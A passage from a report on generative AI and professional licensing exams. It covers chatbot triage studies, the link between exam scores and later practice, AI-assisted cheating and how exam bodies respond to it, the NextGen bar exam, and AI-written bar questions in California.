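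The models also responded well to danger once they knew about it, correcting the patient's unsafe plan, such as going to sleep, in 8 of 9 cases. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, the early self-care advice disappeared from all 12 combinations, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply. The study is small, with each case run once per model and condition, and the researchers present it as a demonstration. It suggests that better instructions can more easily get a model to ask questions before giving advice than get it to ask the most important ones.

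A larger test by some of the same researchers gave a similar result. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) reconstructed 500 cases from medical dialogues and other sources, then checked what 11 models did at each point in the conversation on part of the set. When the right step was to ask for more information, models with a brief prompt did so only 33.5 per cent of the time. The models often recommended medical care before they had the details they needed, which is a safer mistake than false reassurance.

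Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on sorting 45 cases into emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care, ten times each. The most accurate model, o1-mini, scored 74 per cent, and later models showed no overall improvement. Models' exam scores rose a great deal over a similar period. One possible reason for the difference is that an exam question normally has an agreed answer, while doctors often disagree about how urgently someone needs care.

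That disagreement was part of the dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested the product on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies. One critic, quoted by Advisory Board (2026), worried about "the false sense of security these systems create". OpenAI replied that people do not normally use the product this way, because it is designed for them to ask follow-up questions and add context.

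Fraile Navarro and colleagues re-examined the released cases and found that the 52 per cent came from only four of the 60, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. The original instructions also told the model to answer with a letter and not to ask questions. When the researchers ran the same four cases on six other leading models, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 per cent of responses with the original wording and format.

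However, the figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. Every one of those errors was advice to see a doctor the same day instead of going to an emergency department, and many of the free-text answers told the patient to seek faster care if a further check went badly. A physician who reviewed a sample of the free-text answers judged 20 of 23 to be safe. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots endanger people. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is also fair, but it holds only if the model asks about the right thing and the patient reads to the end and replies.

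A study with real patients gave a more encouraging result. Researchers tested Google's AMIE, a system built to interview patients and suggest diagnoses, on people with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic while a human supervised each conversation live. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that most conversations reached the end and that the supervisors never had to stop one for safety. The researchers call it an initial feasibility study and ask for larger comparative ones. Still, it shows that a system can take a history if its developers build and test it for that purpose, and an exam score would not have shown whether they had done so.

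Models may also be weaker while a diagnosis is still uncertain. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, found that models were consistently worse at listing the possible diagnoses than at naming the final one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The newest models did better than the older ones, and the researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, so current products may perform better than the tested models did.

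In law, GPT-4.1 showed a similar split within a single test, the Polish appeal exam, doing far better on the multiple-choice paper than on the written judgment.

### Whether the exams predict how well people practise

If a pass shows only that a model has knowledge, it might show only that about a person too. Researchers can check this by comparing people's exam scores with how they later perform.

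In medicine, higher exam scores are modestly associated with fewer patient deaths. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied graduates of foreign medical schools who treated patients with heart attacks or heart failure in Pennsylvania hospitals. They adjusted for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and between hospitals. Each extra point on Step 2 Clinical Knowledge was associated with a 0.2 per cent fall in deaths, so a difference of 20 points, roughly one standard deviation, corresponded to a fall of about 4 per cent. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that would mean four fewer deaths. A difference of this size matters across a health system but would be very hard to see in one doctor's record.

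Gray and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for the internal medicine certification exam. Patients of newly trained hospital doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8 per cent less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors during residency did not predict deaths. Some of the researchers worked for the body that runs the exam, which has an interest in the result. If the result holds, it weakens the argument that other requirements, such as supervisors' ratings, make up for what an exam misses.

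The evidence for the bar exam is weaker. Researchers found little relationship between attorneys' scores on the exam and ratings of their effectiveness as lawyers. Ratings are a cruder measure than patient deaths, and a lawyer's work is harder to judge from outside, so some of the difference between the professions may come from the measurements.

All these studies are also limited to doctors and lawyers who have qualified, because nobody can observe how people who never passed would have treated patients or represented clients. An exam could keep out dangerous candidates and still be a poor guide to the differences among those who pass. The medical studies found that higher scores went with better results even among doctors who had passed, which makes it plausible that people well below the pass mark would do worse. The bar study gives much less reason to think the same of lawyers.

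Mueller's defence therefore works best as an argument for screening. Someone who does not know what ketoacidosis is should not treat patients alone, and an exam is an easy way to find that out, however well a chatbot scores on it. The defence gives much less support to the claim that a person who passes is ready to practise. For doctors, residency provides at least some of the missing evidence of readiness, but a new lawyer's clients usually have only the law degree to rely on.

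*Validity, Competence, and the Bar Exam* argued in 2017, years before ChatGPT, that the exam "tests too much and too little". Candidates memorise hundreds of rules they will never use, and some get a licence without knowing how to interview a client or negotiate. AI makes the memorising harder to justify because a lawyer can now look up most rules in seconds, but a lawyer who knows none of them will struggle to notice a wrong answer.

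Screening also works only if candidates answer without help. In 2023, Mueller thought that someone who knew little about physical therapy was unlikely to pass with GPT-4's help, and that a better-prepared candidate could use it only to fill gaps. With a hidden phone and a model that scores above 90 per cent, a candidate who had learned nothing could pass many of these exams.

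## Keeping AI out of the exam room, or letting it in

A candidate who wants to cheat can now use a chatbot on a phone instead of notes, a stolen paper or an accomplice who knows the subject. Most exam bodies have responded by tightening control over where and how candidates sit the exam. Others in the testing business argue that candidates should be allowed to use AI in at least part of the exam, since they will have it at work.

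### How candidates can use AI to cheat, and the defences

Candidates can get help most easily when they take the exam at home, on their own computers, while a supervisor or software watches through the webcam. One accountancy student said a friend had photographed exam questions and put them into a chatbot, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. An executive at the test security firm Caveon said in an article on FindLaw that cheating rings can sometimes take over a candidate's computer remotely and answer the questions.

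The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) uses biometric software to check the identity of candidates who sit its exams remotely. They must stay in view of the webcam throughout and may not go to the toilet or pick up their phones, according to ICAEW's *Exam centre versus remote invigilation* (2026). But a webcam shows only part of a room that the candidate has chosen. A test centre supplies the computer, and its staff can search candidates and watch them from every side. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy warns CPA candidates that test centre staff will inspect their water bottles for notes.

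Wearable devices let candidates bring AI into the test centre. In May 2026, three people wearing AI glasses were caught in South Korean certification exams for electrical and fire protection engineers (Jung, 2026, *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble*). Others used the glasses in an English test whose results often count in hiring (Liu, 2026, *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*). One Korean medical school tells supervisors to watch for unusually thick frames and for students who keep touching them. This advice is already becoming outdated, because Samsung's newest glasses have slim frames, no display and voice control.

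Inspecting glasses by hand is more reliable than trying to spot smart glasses across a room. Prometric, whose test centres host the USMLE and the CPA exam, has inspected candidates' glasses by hand in the United States since October 2016. Candidates take them off for inspection when they arrive and after every break, according to ECFMG (2016), the body that certifies foreign medical graduates. The inspections were introduced to find cameras that could copy questions, but they may also find devices that answer them. Some exam bodies also ban the devices by name. UCNS's *Exam-Day Instructions for In-Person Testing Centers*, for neurologists seeking certification in a subspecialty, prohibits any glasses with electronics. In Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), one expert calls a recent case in New Zealand "the tip of the iceberg"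 and doubts that bans will be enough.

People also copy secure questions to sell them to later candidates. Thieves could do this with hidden cameras before chatbots existed, but they needed someone to work out the answers, which a model can now do in minutes. The usual defence is a larger pool of questions. If thieves copy 200 questions and those are all the exam body owns, a buyer has seen the whole exam, but if each 200-question exam is drawn at random from a pool of 2,000, the buyer will have seen about 20 of its questions. A larger pool costs more because every extra question needs an author, reviewers and a trial.

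### ACCA's decision to end most remote exams

The best-known policy change came from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British body with about 258,000 members and 530,000 students worldwide. Its main qualification is a certification, though it can also lead to the UK audit qualification. Like many other bodies, ACCA introduced remote exams during the Covid pandemic. In late 2025 it announced that it would stop offering them in every country where it has exam centres.

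ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said that AI had pushed cheating to a "tipping point" and that cheating methods were improving faster than safeguards, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns* also quotes her on older ways of cheating in exam halls, including "formulas up your arm, things down your sock". Accountants also cheated before chatbots were common. In 2022, EY agreed to a $100 million settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over claims that its auditors had cheated on accounting exams and that the firm had then misled investigators.

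ACCA made the change in two stages, according to its guidance to students. From 4 November 2025, students in countries with exam centres could no longer buy remote sittings of on-demand exams, which candidates take at a time they choose, but could still use those they had already bought. From March 2026, the main exams, held in fixed sessions, moved to centres too. Students in countries without a centre can still sit remotely, and a diploma in sustainability remains available remotely everywhere. ACCA cancels the result of anyone who sits a remote exam in a different country from the one they gave when booking.

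Some candidates now have to travel much further. PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025) reports that students complained that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none, and that one student expected a 280-mile round trip for each exam. VICTVS (2026), which sells remote exam services and so has an interest in the outcome, quotes a student in Perth, Australia, whose nearest centre was a four-and-a-half-hour flight away. Australia has centres, so the country-based exception does not help that student. A disabled student asked what ACCA would do for people like them, and ACCA says it will make adjustments at its centres.

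The number of candidates did not fall after the change. In March 2026, the first session under the new rule, 92,224 people entered (ACCA, 2026), compared with 90,707 a year earlier (The Accountant, 2025). Some students may still have given up because of the travel, which the total would not show.

Across the 11 papers with published results, the average pass rate was about 47 per cent in March 2026 and 46 per cent in March 2024. Some students had expected a drop if many people had been cheating at home, but the lack of one is weak evidence of how common cheating was, because few candidates had been sitting remotely. In the March 2024 results, ACCA (2024) counted 2,243 remote sittings among 33,403 on-demand exams, or about 7 per cent. If the share was the same in the main exams, one remote candidate in ten cheated, and cheating turned a 50 per cent chance of passing into a certainty, then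 ending it would lower the overall pass rate by about a third of a percentage point. Individual papers' rates often move by several points for other reasons.

### Other exams that dropped or kept remote sittings

The organisation that runs the LSAT, the main US law school admission test, made a similar move in August 2026. Most American lawyers had to do well on it or a rival test to get into law school, though the LSAT is not a licensing exam. The ABA Journal reported that the organisation had already suspended online testing in mainland China, where the last test was in October 2025, to try to shut down cheating services.

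The LSAT's exceptions depend on distance instead of country. Krinsky (2026) explains in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that people may ask to sit remotely if they can document living more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a test centre, or if they have approved medical needs that a centre cannot meet. The accountancy student in Perth would qualify under the distance rule, while the one facing a 280-mile round trip would qualify only if each leg took more than three hours. The LSAT's organisers also planned to offer more places at centres than there were candidates the previous year. Their approach excludes fewer people but keeps more remote exams, and so more risk.

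Licensing bodies can have reasons other than AI to return to in-person exams. California did so in July 2025 after technical failures disrupted its partly remote bar exam in February.

Other British bodies kept remote sittings. In July 2026 ICAEW still let students sit Certificate Level exams, the first stage of its qualification, at home or in a centre, and noted that remote slots were often available the same or next day. Someone who cheats at that stage still has to pass harder papers later, so the risk is lower than in a final exam. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries ran both remote and in-centre exams in 2025, according to its *New and updated resources for September exams* (2025). The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which supervises these bodies' audit and actuarial work, did not tell them all to follow ACCA. *The Financial Reporting Council’s report on its supervision of the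 professional bodies* (2026) says that remote assessment and AI tools had raised the risk of misconduct, and that the bodies offering audit qualifications had strengthened security, supervision and discipline in response.

The US exams for doctors and CPAs were already held at test centres, so their owners had no remote programme to withdraw. Nursing may go the other way, as the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the nurses' licensing exam, is developing an online version. When test centres closed during the pandemic, new nurses could not get licensed, and the council took three months to get the centres reopened. Its chief executive, Phil Dickison, also wants to spare candidates long journeys. But he says today's remote exams "don't meet our standard for security and integrity", and in NCSBN's *The Necessity of Innovation* (2025) he ruled out a launch in 2026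 and declined to set a date. The nursing council and ACCA agree that current remote exams are not secure enough, but differ on whether better technology can fix them.

### How many flagged candidates would be innocent

Statistical checks flag patterns that honest candidates rarely produce. Two neighbours may share an improbable number of identical wrong answers. A candidate may answer hard questions as quickly as easy ones, or do much better on old questions, which might have leaked, than on new ones. Help from AI is harder to detect than copying from a neighbour, because a strong model makes few mistakes and correct answers all look alike.

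Even a good check for cheating will flag some innocent people. Suppose 10,000 people sit an exam and 200 of them cheat. A check that flags 80 per cent of the cheats and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 160 cheats and 98 of the 9,800 honest candidates, so 38 per cent of the people flagged would be innocent.

The table shows what happens when the assumed rates change. All the figures are invented, since the true rate of cheating is unknown.

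| Assumptions, for 10,000 candidates | Cheats flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% cheat; check flags 80% of cheats and 1% of others | 160 of 200 | 98 | 38% |
| 0.5% cheat; same check | 40 of 50 | about 100 | 71% |
| 2% cheat; stricter check flags 50% of cheats and 0.1% of others | 100 of 200 | about 10 | 9% |

In the second row, better security has cut cheating by three quarters, and most of the people flagged are now innocent. An exam body that moves to test centres should therefore trust its statistical flags less than before, unless it also makes the check stricter. In the third row the check is stricter, but it misses half the cheats.

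ACCA can remove students from its register for misconduct, a penalty that needs more evidence than a flag. Video of the session may show what the candidate was doing. A supervised resit is also useful, because an honest candidate should usually get a similar score again, while someone who relied on a chatbot probably won't.

### The case for allowing AI

Every defence so far assumes that help from AI makes an exam result unreliable. The opposite view is that an exam without AI tests people for a kind of work that is disappearing. Universities are having the same argument, and in November 2026 a provost called going back to in-person exams "the worst thing we could do" and a poor test of students' skills, in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). The case for allowing AI is weaker for licensing, because an exam with unrestricted AI could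 no longer screen out people who lack basic knowledge.

Kaplan (2026), an education company that sells professional assessments, proposes a compromise in which candidates first show their basic knowledge without AI, then apply their judgement with AI available. In medicine, examiners might mark how a candidate handles an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses, or whether they notice what a diagnostic program has missed. The skills Kaplan wants to test include spotting errors, justifying overruling the AI, and knowing when not to use it.

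Kaplan's main evidence is that courts have made more than 1,900 rulings about filings that cite non-existent cases. It argues that the lawyers knew the law but that nobody had tested whether they could recognise a confident mistake by AI. This is only partly convincing, because a lawyer can discover that a case does not exist by looking it up, and someone who remembers to do so in an exam may still skip it when busy at work. Kaplan would also gain business from a second exam and from the regular retesting it recommends throughout a career.

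Kaplan itself says the work of designing such exams "is mostly ahead of us". Management accounting may be starting to change. AICPA & CIMA says the Management level of its case study exam has no "Generative AI upgrade" for now, which suggests it has made or considered one at another level. But the upgrade could mean questions about AI rather than permission to use it.

The hardest problem is separating the candidate's skill from the tool's. Suppose a model working alone would score 95 out of 100. A candidate who copies every answer gets 95, and an expert who corrects some of the mistakes might get 98. An ordinary pass mark would let both through, and a pass mark of 97 would make a licence depend on one or two questions. Panels that set pass marks would face the same difficulty, because even a barely competent candidate with AI would get nearly every question right. A live chatbot may also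 give two candidates different answers to the same question, and its developer may update it between sittings, so candidates' scores would not be comparable.

An exam body could avoid much of this by giving every candidate the same AI-written document with known errors, so that any difference in marks would come from the candidates. Suppose the document is a tax memo with 20 statements, five of them wrong. Examiners would have to deduct marks for rejecting correct statements, because otherwise a candidate who rejected all 20 would get full marks. The exam body would also need to replace the errors regularly, as newer models stop making the old ones. It would still have to ban live chatbots during the exam, because candidates could ask them to find the errors.

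## Changes to what the exams test

The newest American bar exam includes tasks in which candidates find and correct mistakes in someone else's draft, which is similar to checking an AI's output. The NCBE approved the redesign in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so generative AI did not prompt it. Most other recent changes to licensing exams also have causes that predate generative AI, and some have made the exams less practical. The influence of AI is clearest in Ontario's proposal to abolish its bar exams and in the AI topics that accountancy and finance bodies have added to their syllabuses.

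### How the NextGen bar exam came about

The NCBE set up a task force in January 2018 to study what new lawyers need to know and be able to do. It first met with more than 400 judges, law teachers, bar officials and practising lawyers, according to *The Bar Exam Enters a New Era* (Gundersen, 2026). Many wanted the exam to test more practical skills, and some worried that its multiple-choice questions demanded more knowledge than a beginner needs. The task force then ran a survey asking lawyers who had supervised new colleagues what those colleagues did at work. More than 14,000 replied in August and September 2019, according to a history of the project in the NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner (2026).

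The NCBE used that survey to decide which subjects and skills to test, but the lawyers who answered it in 2019 were describing juniors who had no chatbots. If juniors now write fewer first drafts and check more of them, an exam built on those answers will give too much weight to drafting and too little to checking. The NCBE has called for a new national study of legal practice, which could measure such a shift. Candidates may wait years for an exam based on the results, since nearly seven years passed between the last survey and the first NextGen exam.

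### What the new exam contains

The exam takes nine hours over a day and a half, compared with twelve hours for the old one. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) gives the number of questions, the time candidates typically need and the share of the score:

| Question type | Number | Average time for each | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate multiple-choice questions | 120 | 1.8 minutes | 49% |
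| Integrated question sets | 6 | 24 minutes | 21% |
| Performance tasks | 3 | 60 minutes | 30% |

Some multiple-choice questions have six options, two of them correct, and candidates get partial credit for choosing one. An integrated question set is a group of questions about one client's problem. Some sets focus on drafting, while others focus on advising a client and mix short written answers with multiple choice. In a performance task, candidates write a longer piece using a file of facts and a small library of legal materials.

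The NCBE lists seven skills for the NextGen bar exam: legal research, legal writing, spotting and analysing issues, investigating facts, advising clients, negotiating, and managing the relationship with a client. Candidates demonstrate all of them by typing or choosing an option, so they have to know what to ask a client but do not have to get a nervous or confused one to answer. In England, the second stage of the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, which dates from 2022, tests client work more directly by having candidates interview an actor playing a client.

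The new exam differs less from the old one than the list of skills suggests. Separate multiple-choice questions make up 49 per cent of the score, down from half, and the sets about advising clients contain further multiple-choice questions. The main change is in the rest of the exam, where the essays have been dropped and performance tasks have risen from 20 to 30 per cent of the score. Candidates receive a single overall score, so a state cannot tell whether someone's good memory made up for poor drafting.

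Candidates still have to memorise the rules on many topics in eight main subjects, including contracts, evidence and property, although they get legal materials for the performance tasks and some other questions. According to NCBE's *About the NextGen UBE*, candidates will get legal materials with every family law question until February 2028, but from July 2028 the NCBE will test family law in the same way as the main subjects, so candidates will have to memorise more of it.

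The NCBE considered giving candidates more material to consult. In early trials, it gave some participants the Federal Rules of Evidence and others nothing to consult on those rules. Those with the rules took longer, did not score higher, and said they had mostly used them to check answers they had already reached. The NCBE took this as support for leaving such materials out. The finding may partly reflect how the participants had studied, since law students who expect closed-book exams get little practice at looking up rules quickly.

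Candidates take the exam on their own laptops in a supervised room, using a secure browser that has a spell checker and a notepad but no chatbot. The seven skills the exam tests do not include using AI or checking its output.

Early signs suggest that the practical questions test something other than memory. At a conference in November 2026, staff from a bar preparation company said that students with little practical experience found the skills tasks harder, according to Law School Academic Support Blog's *Bar Prep in the Big Easy* (2026). Some had trouble with short answers that had to follow precise instructions. These are tutors' impressions, though, and nobody has yet compared the scores of students with and without that experience.

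### A sample task, and what an AI system could do with it

In most of the legal-writing tasks, candidates assess and improve an existing text instead of drafting a new one, according to Chanvisanuruk's *Strengthening Bar Skills Through Document Evaluation* (2026). In one published sample, they must find, explain and correct five mistakes in a draft complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

In an invented example, a delivery van has hit a cyclist from Ohio, and a colleague has drafted a complaint against the delivery company to file in federal court. Federal courts can hear an ordinary injury claim only if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The file contains a police report, records of $95,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and a note about the company.

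| What the draft contains | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the claim is worth $75,000 | The amount must be more than $75,000 | State that it exceeds $75,000, as the bills and lost wages show |
| A statement that the company is a citizen of Delaware, where it is incorporated | A company is also a citizen of the state where it has its headquarters | Add Indiana, which the file gives as the headquarters |
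| Allegations that the driver was careless and the cyclist was hurt | Nothing connects the two | Allege that the carelessness caused the injuries |
| A collision on 5 May | The police report gives 3 May | Change the date |
| No request at the end | A complaint must ask for a remedy | Ask for damages |

A candidate needs to know some procedure and some negligence law, and to read the file closely. A leading AI model would probably find all five mistakes, because the rules are standard textbook material and models are good at spotting dates that don't match between two documents. In 2023, GPT-4 already earned passing marks on the old exam's practical tasks, and models have improved a great deal since. The models that failed Poland's written appeal exam had to write a whole judgment, which gave them far more chances to misapply the law than a list of corrections would.

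The exercise is easier than the same work in an office for two reasons. Candidates know that there are five mistakes, so someone who has found four will keep looking. They can also trust the file, whereas in practice the police report might have the wrong date, and a careful lawyer would ask the cyclist. The best evidence of models' weakness comes from medicine, where they often fail to ask for information they haven't been given. A written task with a complete file cannot test for that.

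The move from recall to skills therefore makes the exam more like a lawyer's work without making it much harder for AI. Supplying the law may even help a model, because it is then less likely to invent a case from memory. An exam body that wanted tasks that are difficult for current models would do better to withhold an important fact until candidates ask for it, as an interview with an actor can.

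### The first sitting

In May 2026 the NCBE declared the NextGen bar exam ready, after a full trial in January that more than 99 per cent of about 1,500 participants completed. In July, 3,290 people in ten states and territories turned up or were ready to sit the real exam, and 2,640 (about 80 per cent) finished it. Nearly all the others were in Washington State, where a network problem at a convention centre in Yakima prevented 647 people from taking the exam, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026).

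Some sites in Missouri and Maryland also had delays. Mehta reports in *The First ‘NextGen’ Bar Exam in July Had Some Major Issues* that candidates in Missouri called the day a "tech disasterclass". The NCBE replied that its software had worked as designed and that the networks at particular sites had caused the trouble. That may be true, but the NCBE had chosen a system that depended on those sites. In 2022 it considered commercial test centres, which would have provided more uniform equipment. It decided against them partly because they have too few seats for everyone to sit the exam at once, and spreading it over more days would have required more questions. Candidates for the medical and CPA exams already use such centres.

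*NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026) reports that Washington held a makeup exam for 171 people on 3 September and offered others admission without an exam. The NCBE's $50,000 contribution comes to about $77 for each of the 647 people affected. In August, the ABA's policymaking body urged more oversight of the bar exam, according to Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures*. Researchers could one day compare the disciplinary records of Washington lawyers who took the exam that year with those of lawyers admitted without it, though the comparison would be imperfect because people who expected to fail had more reason to accept the offer.

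More candidates passed in most of the states that switched. These are the results for the five states with at least 100 candidates, leaving out Washington because so many people there missed the exam. They come from NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026):

| State | Passing score, old exam | Passing score, NextGen | Pass rate, July 2025 | Pass rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 266 | 616 | 58% | 63% |
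| Idaho | 270 | 616 | 81% | 80% |
| Maryland | 266 | 616 | 63% | 69% |
| Missouri | 260 | 610 | 79% | 77% |
| Oregon | 270 | 615 | 75% | 80% |

The combined pass rate in these states rose from about 69 to 73 per cent. Over the same year, the pass rate fell in 29 of the 34 places that kept the old uniform exam and had published results for both years. Schwartz found that the average score on the old multiple-choice test had, over time, been nearly the same whether or not the states that have now switched were included, which suggests that weaker candidates in the other places don't explain the difference. The new exam may therefore have been slightly easier to pass, at least in its first sitting.

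Changes in passing standards may explain part of the increase in pass rates. Idaho used to require 270, four points more than Connecticut and Maryland, but all three now require 616 on the new exam. If Connecticut and Maryland kept their standards the same, Idaho lowered its own. Oregon's appears to have dropped too. This does not explain the increases in Connecticut and Maryland, where repeat candidates did much better than those a year earlier. In Maryland, 40 per cent of them passed, up from 26 per cent. Having less to memorise may have helped them, or the exam may have been more lenient, but one sitting is too little evidence to tell which. Thirteen more states will switch in July 2027, which should make the comparison clearer.

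### Ontario's proposal to drop its bar exams

Ontario has considered a much larger change than the American states have. Its would-be lawyers take two multiple-choice exams, one on barristers' work and one on solicitors' work, and can look up the rules in printed materials they bring with them. In September 2025 the Law Society of Ontario proposed replacing the exams with a course in practical skills, partly because of generative AI. The province's attorney general and several lawyers' groups objected.

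AI weakens the case for open-book exams more than for closed-book ones. An open-book exam mostly shows that a candidate can quickly find the right rule and apply it to a short set of facts. Lawyers still need to do that, but AI now does much of it in seconds. A closed-book exam at least shows that candidates know enough law to question a chatbot's answer.

The best argument for keeping the exams is that everyone takes the same one under supervision. Ontario licenses graduates of many law schools, including foreign ones, and a common exam lets the law society compare them. A course needs many assessors, who may apply different standards. Students can also get a chatbot to write any assignment done at home, so the course would need supervised exercises or live performances to show what they can do alone. The law society could keep a short closed-book test of basic rules alongside the course,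 which would address much of the concern about screening.

Other provinces had adopted courses before ChatGPT. Since 2020, new lawyers in Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba have qualified through a programme that includes simulated legal work and a final assessment based on it. British Columbia's reform, unlike Ontario's, started from an existing ten-week course that assessed skills such as interviewing and advocacy and also included written exams. Changing an existing course is a smaller step than replacing the only exams that every new lawyer takes, and is weaker evidence that AI has made such exams obsolete.

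### Accountants write less, and doctors no longer examine actors

The CPA exam changed in January 2024. Every candidate now takes core sections on auditing, financial accounting and tax, and chooses a fourth from business analysis, information systems and tax planning. One of the main reasons for the change was that accounting firms were automating routine work and hiring more people with technical skills. But the profession's leaders approved the new structure in 2020, so they were responding to older kinds of automation, not chatbots.

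The redesign also removed the exam's only writing tasks, which were short business letters and memos. Candidates now answer multiple-choice questions and work through simulations, for example by correcting figures using supporting documents. The timing rules out AI as the reason for the change, although a chatbot can write a competent business memo.

The US medical licensing exam (USMLE) lost a more important practical test. From 2004, candidates had to take Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they took histories from actors playing patients, carried out physical examinations and wrote up their findings. The exam's owners suspended it in March 2020 because of the pandemic and abandoned it in January 2021. Critics had long complained about the cost of the exam and the travel, given that almost all students from US medical schools passed.

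An exam with a high pass rate can still be useful, since students may learn a skill partly because they know it will be tested. Ending Step 2 Clinical Skills looks like a greater loss now that AI models do so well on the written exams. The exam tested whether a candidate could discover what a patient had not mentioned, which written questions cannot do. Medical schools still assess their own students with actors playing patients, but state boards no longer have a common national result.

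Canada also ended its national clinical skills exam in 2021. In Britain, by contrast, medical students who graduate from 2025 must pass a clinical and professional skills assessment, which their own schools run to national requirements. Students avoid long journeys to a few test centres, but each school judges its own students.

The other large change to the USMLE was also unrelated to AI. Since January 2022, candidates have received only a pass or fail on Step 1, which covers basic medical science. Hospitals had been using the scores to choose among applicants for residency, and students were spending much of their time trying to raise them. Licensing boards lost little information from the change because they need to know only whether a candidate passed.

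### AI as an exam subject

Finance and accountancy bodies have responded to AI most directly by adding it to their syllabuses. The CFA Institute added material on machine learning and big data to its exams in 2019. It has since introduced compulsory practical modules, and candidates can choose one on Python programming. ICAEW introduced a revised qualification in September 2025 with more on data and technology, including AI. ACCA plans to launch a redesigned qualification in 2027 that also includes more on AI.

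AI caused these additions, but not the NextGen exam or the new CPA exam. The CFA Institute, however, was responding to the use of AI in investment well before chatbots. Questions about AI have the same limits as other exam questions. A candidate who can explain why a model makes things up may still miss an invented figure in a report, just as someone who knows the rules on conflicts of interest may still break them. A chatbot could also answer most of these questions.

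### Exam questions written with the help of AI

Some exam bodies also want to use AI themselves, mainly to produce questions more cheaply. California's February 2025 bar exam shows what can go wrong. The state had stopped using the NCBE's questions, and the sitting became notorious for crashes and lost answers. Two months later the State Bar of California, which runs the exam, disclosed that ACS Ventures, a testing consultancy, had used AI to help develop 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions.

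A dean at a California law school said the exam was "worse than we imagined", according to Fortune's *California Bar admits it used AI to write questions in February law*. The state's supreme court had not known that the State Bar had used AI. It demanded an account of how the State Bar had used it and how reliable the questions were, according to *California Supreme Court Demands Answers on AI Use in Bar Exam Questions*. In June 2025 the court let first-time candidates who had failed or withdrawn practise provisionally under a licensed lawyer's supervision, according to The Bar Examiner's *Rule Changes* (2025). California went back to the NCBE's multiple-choice questions.

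About 13 per cent of the scored questions were AI-assisted, and the technical failures probably did more harm. But bad questions are a particular danger in a licensing exam, because a wrong official answer takes marks from candidates who know the law and may give them to candidates who guess. Exam bodies usually look for bad questions by trying them out unscored first, as the NextGen exam does with trial questions that candidates cannot tell apart from the others. If the strongest candidates mostly choose the same "wrong" answer, the official one probably needs checking. These checks work equally well on questions by people and by AI, so the stronger complaint against the State Bar is that it did not tell the court or the candidates that it had used AI.

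The NCBE set out its own policy that summer. Scheer (2025), then chair of its board, said in *AI and the Bar Exam* that it had not used AI to develop live questions or score answers for either the old or the new exam. He suggested that AI might one day help with the first two or three of perhaps ten stages in writing a question, by producing raw material for lawyers to refine. The NCBE had already tried out a set of questions, written by AI and people together, on participants who knew the questions were experimental.

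In 2026 the NCBE still described its question writers as law professors, deans, practising lawyers and judges. Two graders mark each written NextGen answer independently, and a further review settles any large disagreement. Replacing one grader with AI would save money, but GPT-4o gave high marks to the failed Polish judgments, which is a reason for caution.

Scheer also promised the states at least a year's notice before the NCBE uses AI to develop or score live questions, with an explanation of what the AI would do. New questions go through review and trials after they are developed, so states would know well over a year before an AI-developed question counted toward any candidate's score.

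## Laws that reserve health care titles and licences for humans

A chatbot can answer a patient's question without sitting an exam, so changing exams does not restrict it. States and professional bodies that want to limit AI in health care have therefore turned to other rules. Some allow only humans to hold a licence. Others bar AI from using protected titles such as "nurse" or from performing reserved acts, so far mostly psychotherapy.

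An invented example helps show what each rule covers. A woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that urinating burns and she needs to go every half hour. The chatbot replies that she probably has a urinary tract infection and the usual treatment is 100 milligrams of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin twice a day for five days. She has some capsules left over from last year. The chatbot has diagnosed her and suggested a dose, which is normally a doctor's work, but it has never called itself a doctor.

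### Who may hold a licence

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be a licensed physician, announcing it under the headline "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor". Its delegates had agreed in June that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August the AMA published a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to patient care. The AMA does not license doctors, so its policy only guides its lobbying, and states can ignore it.

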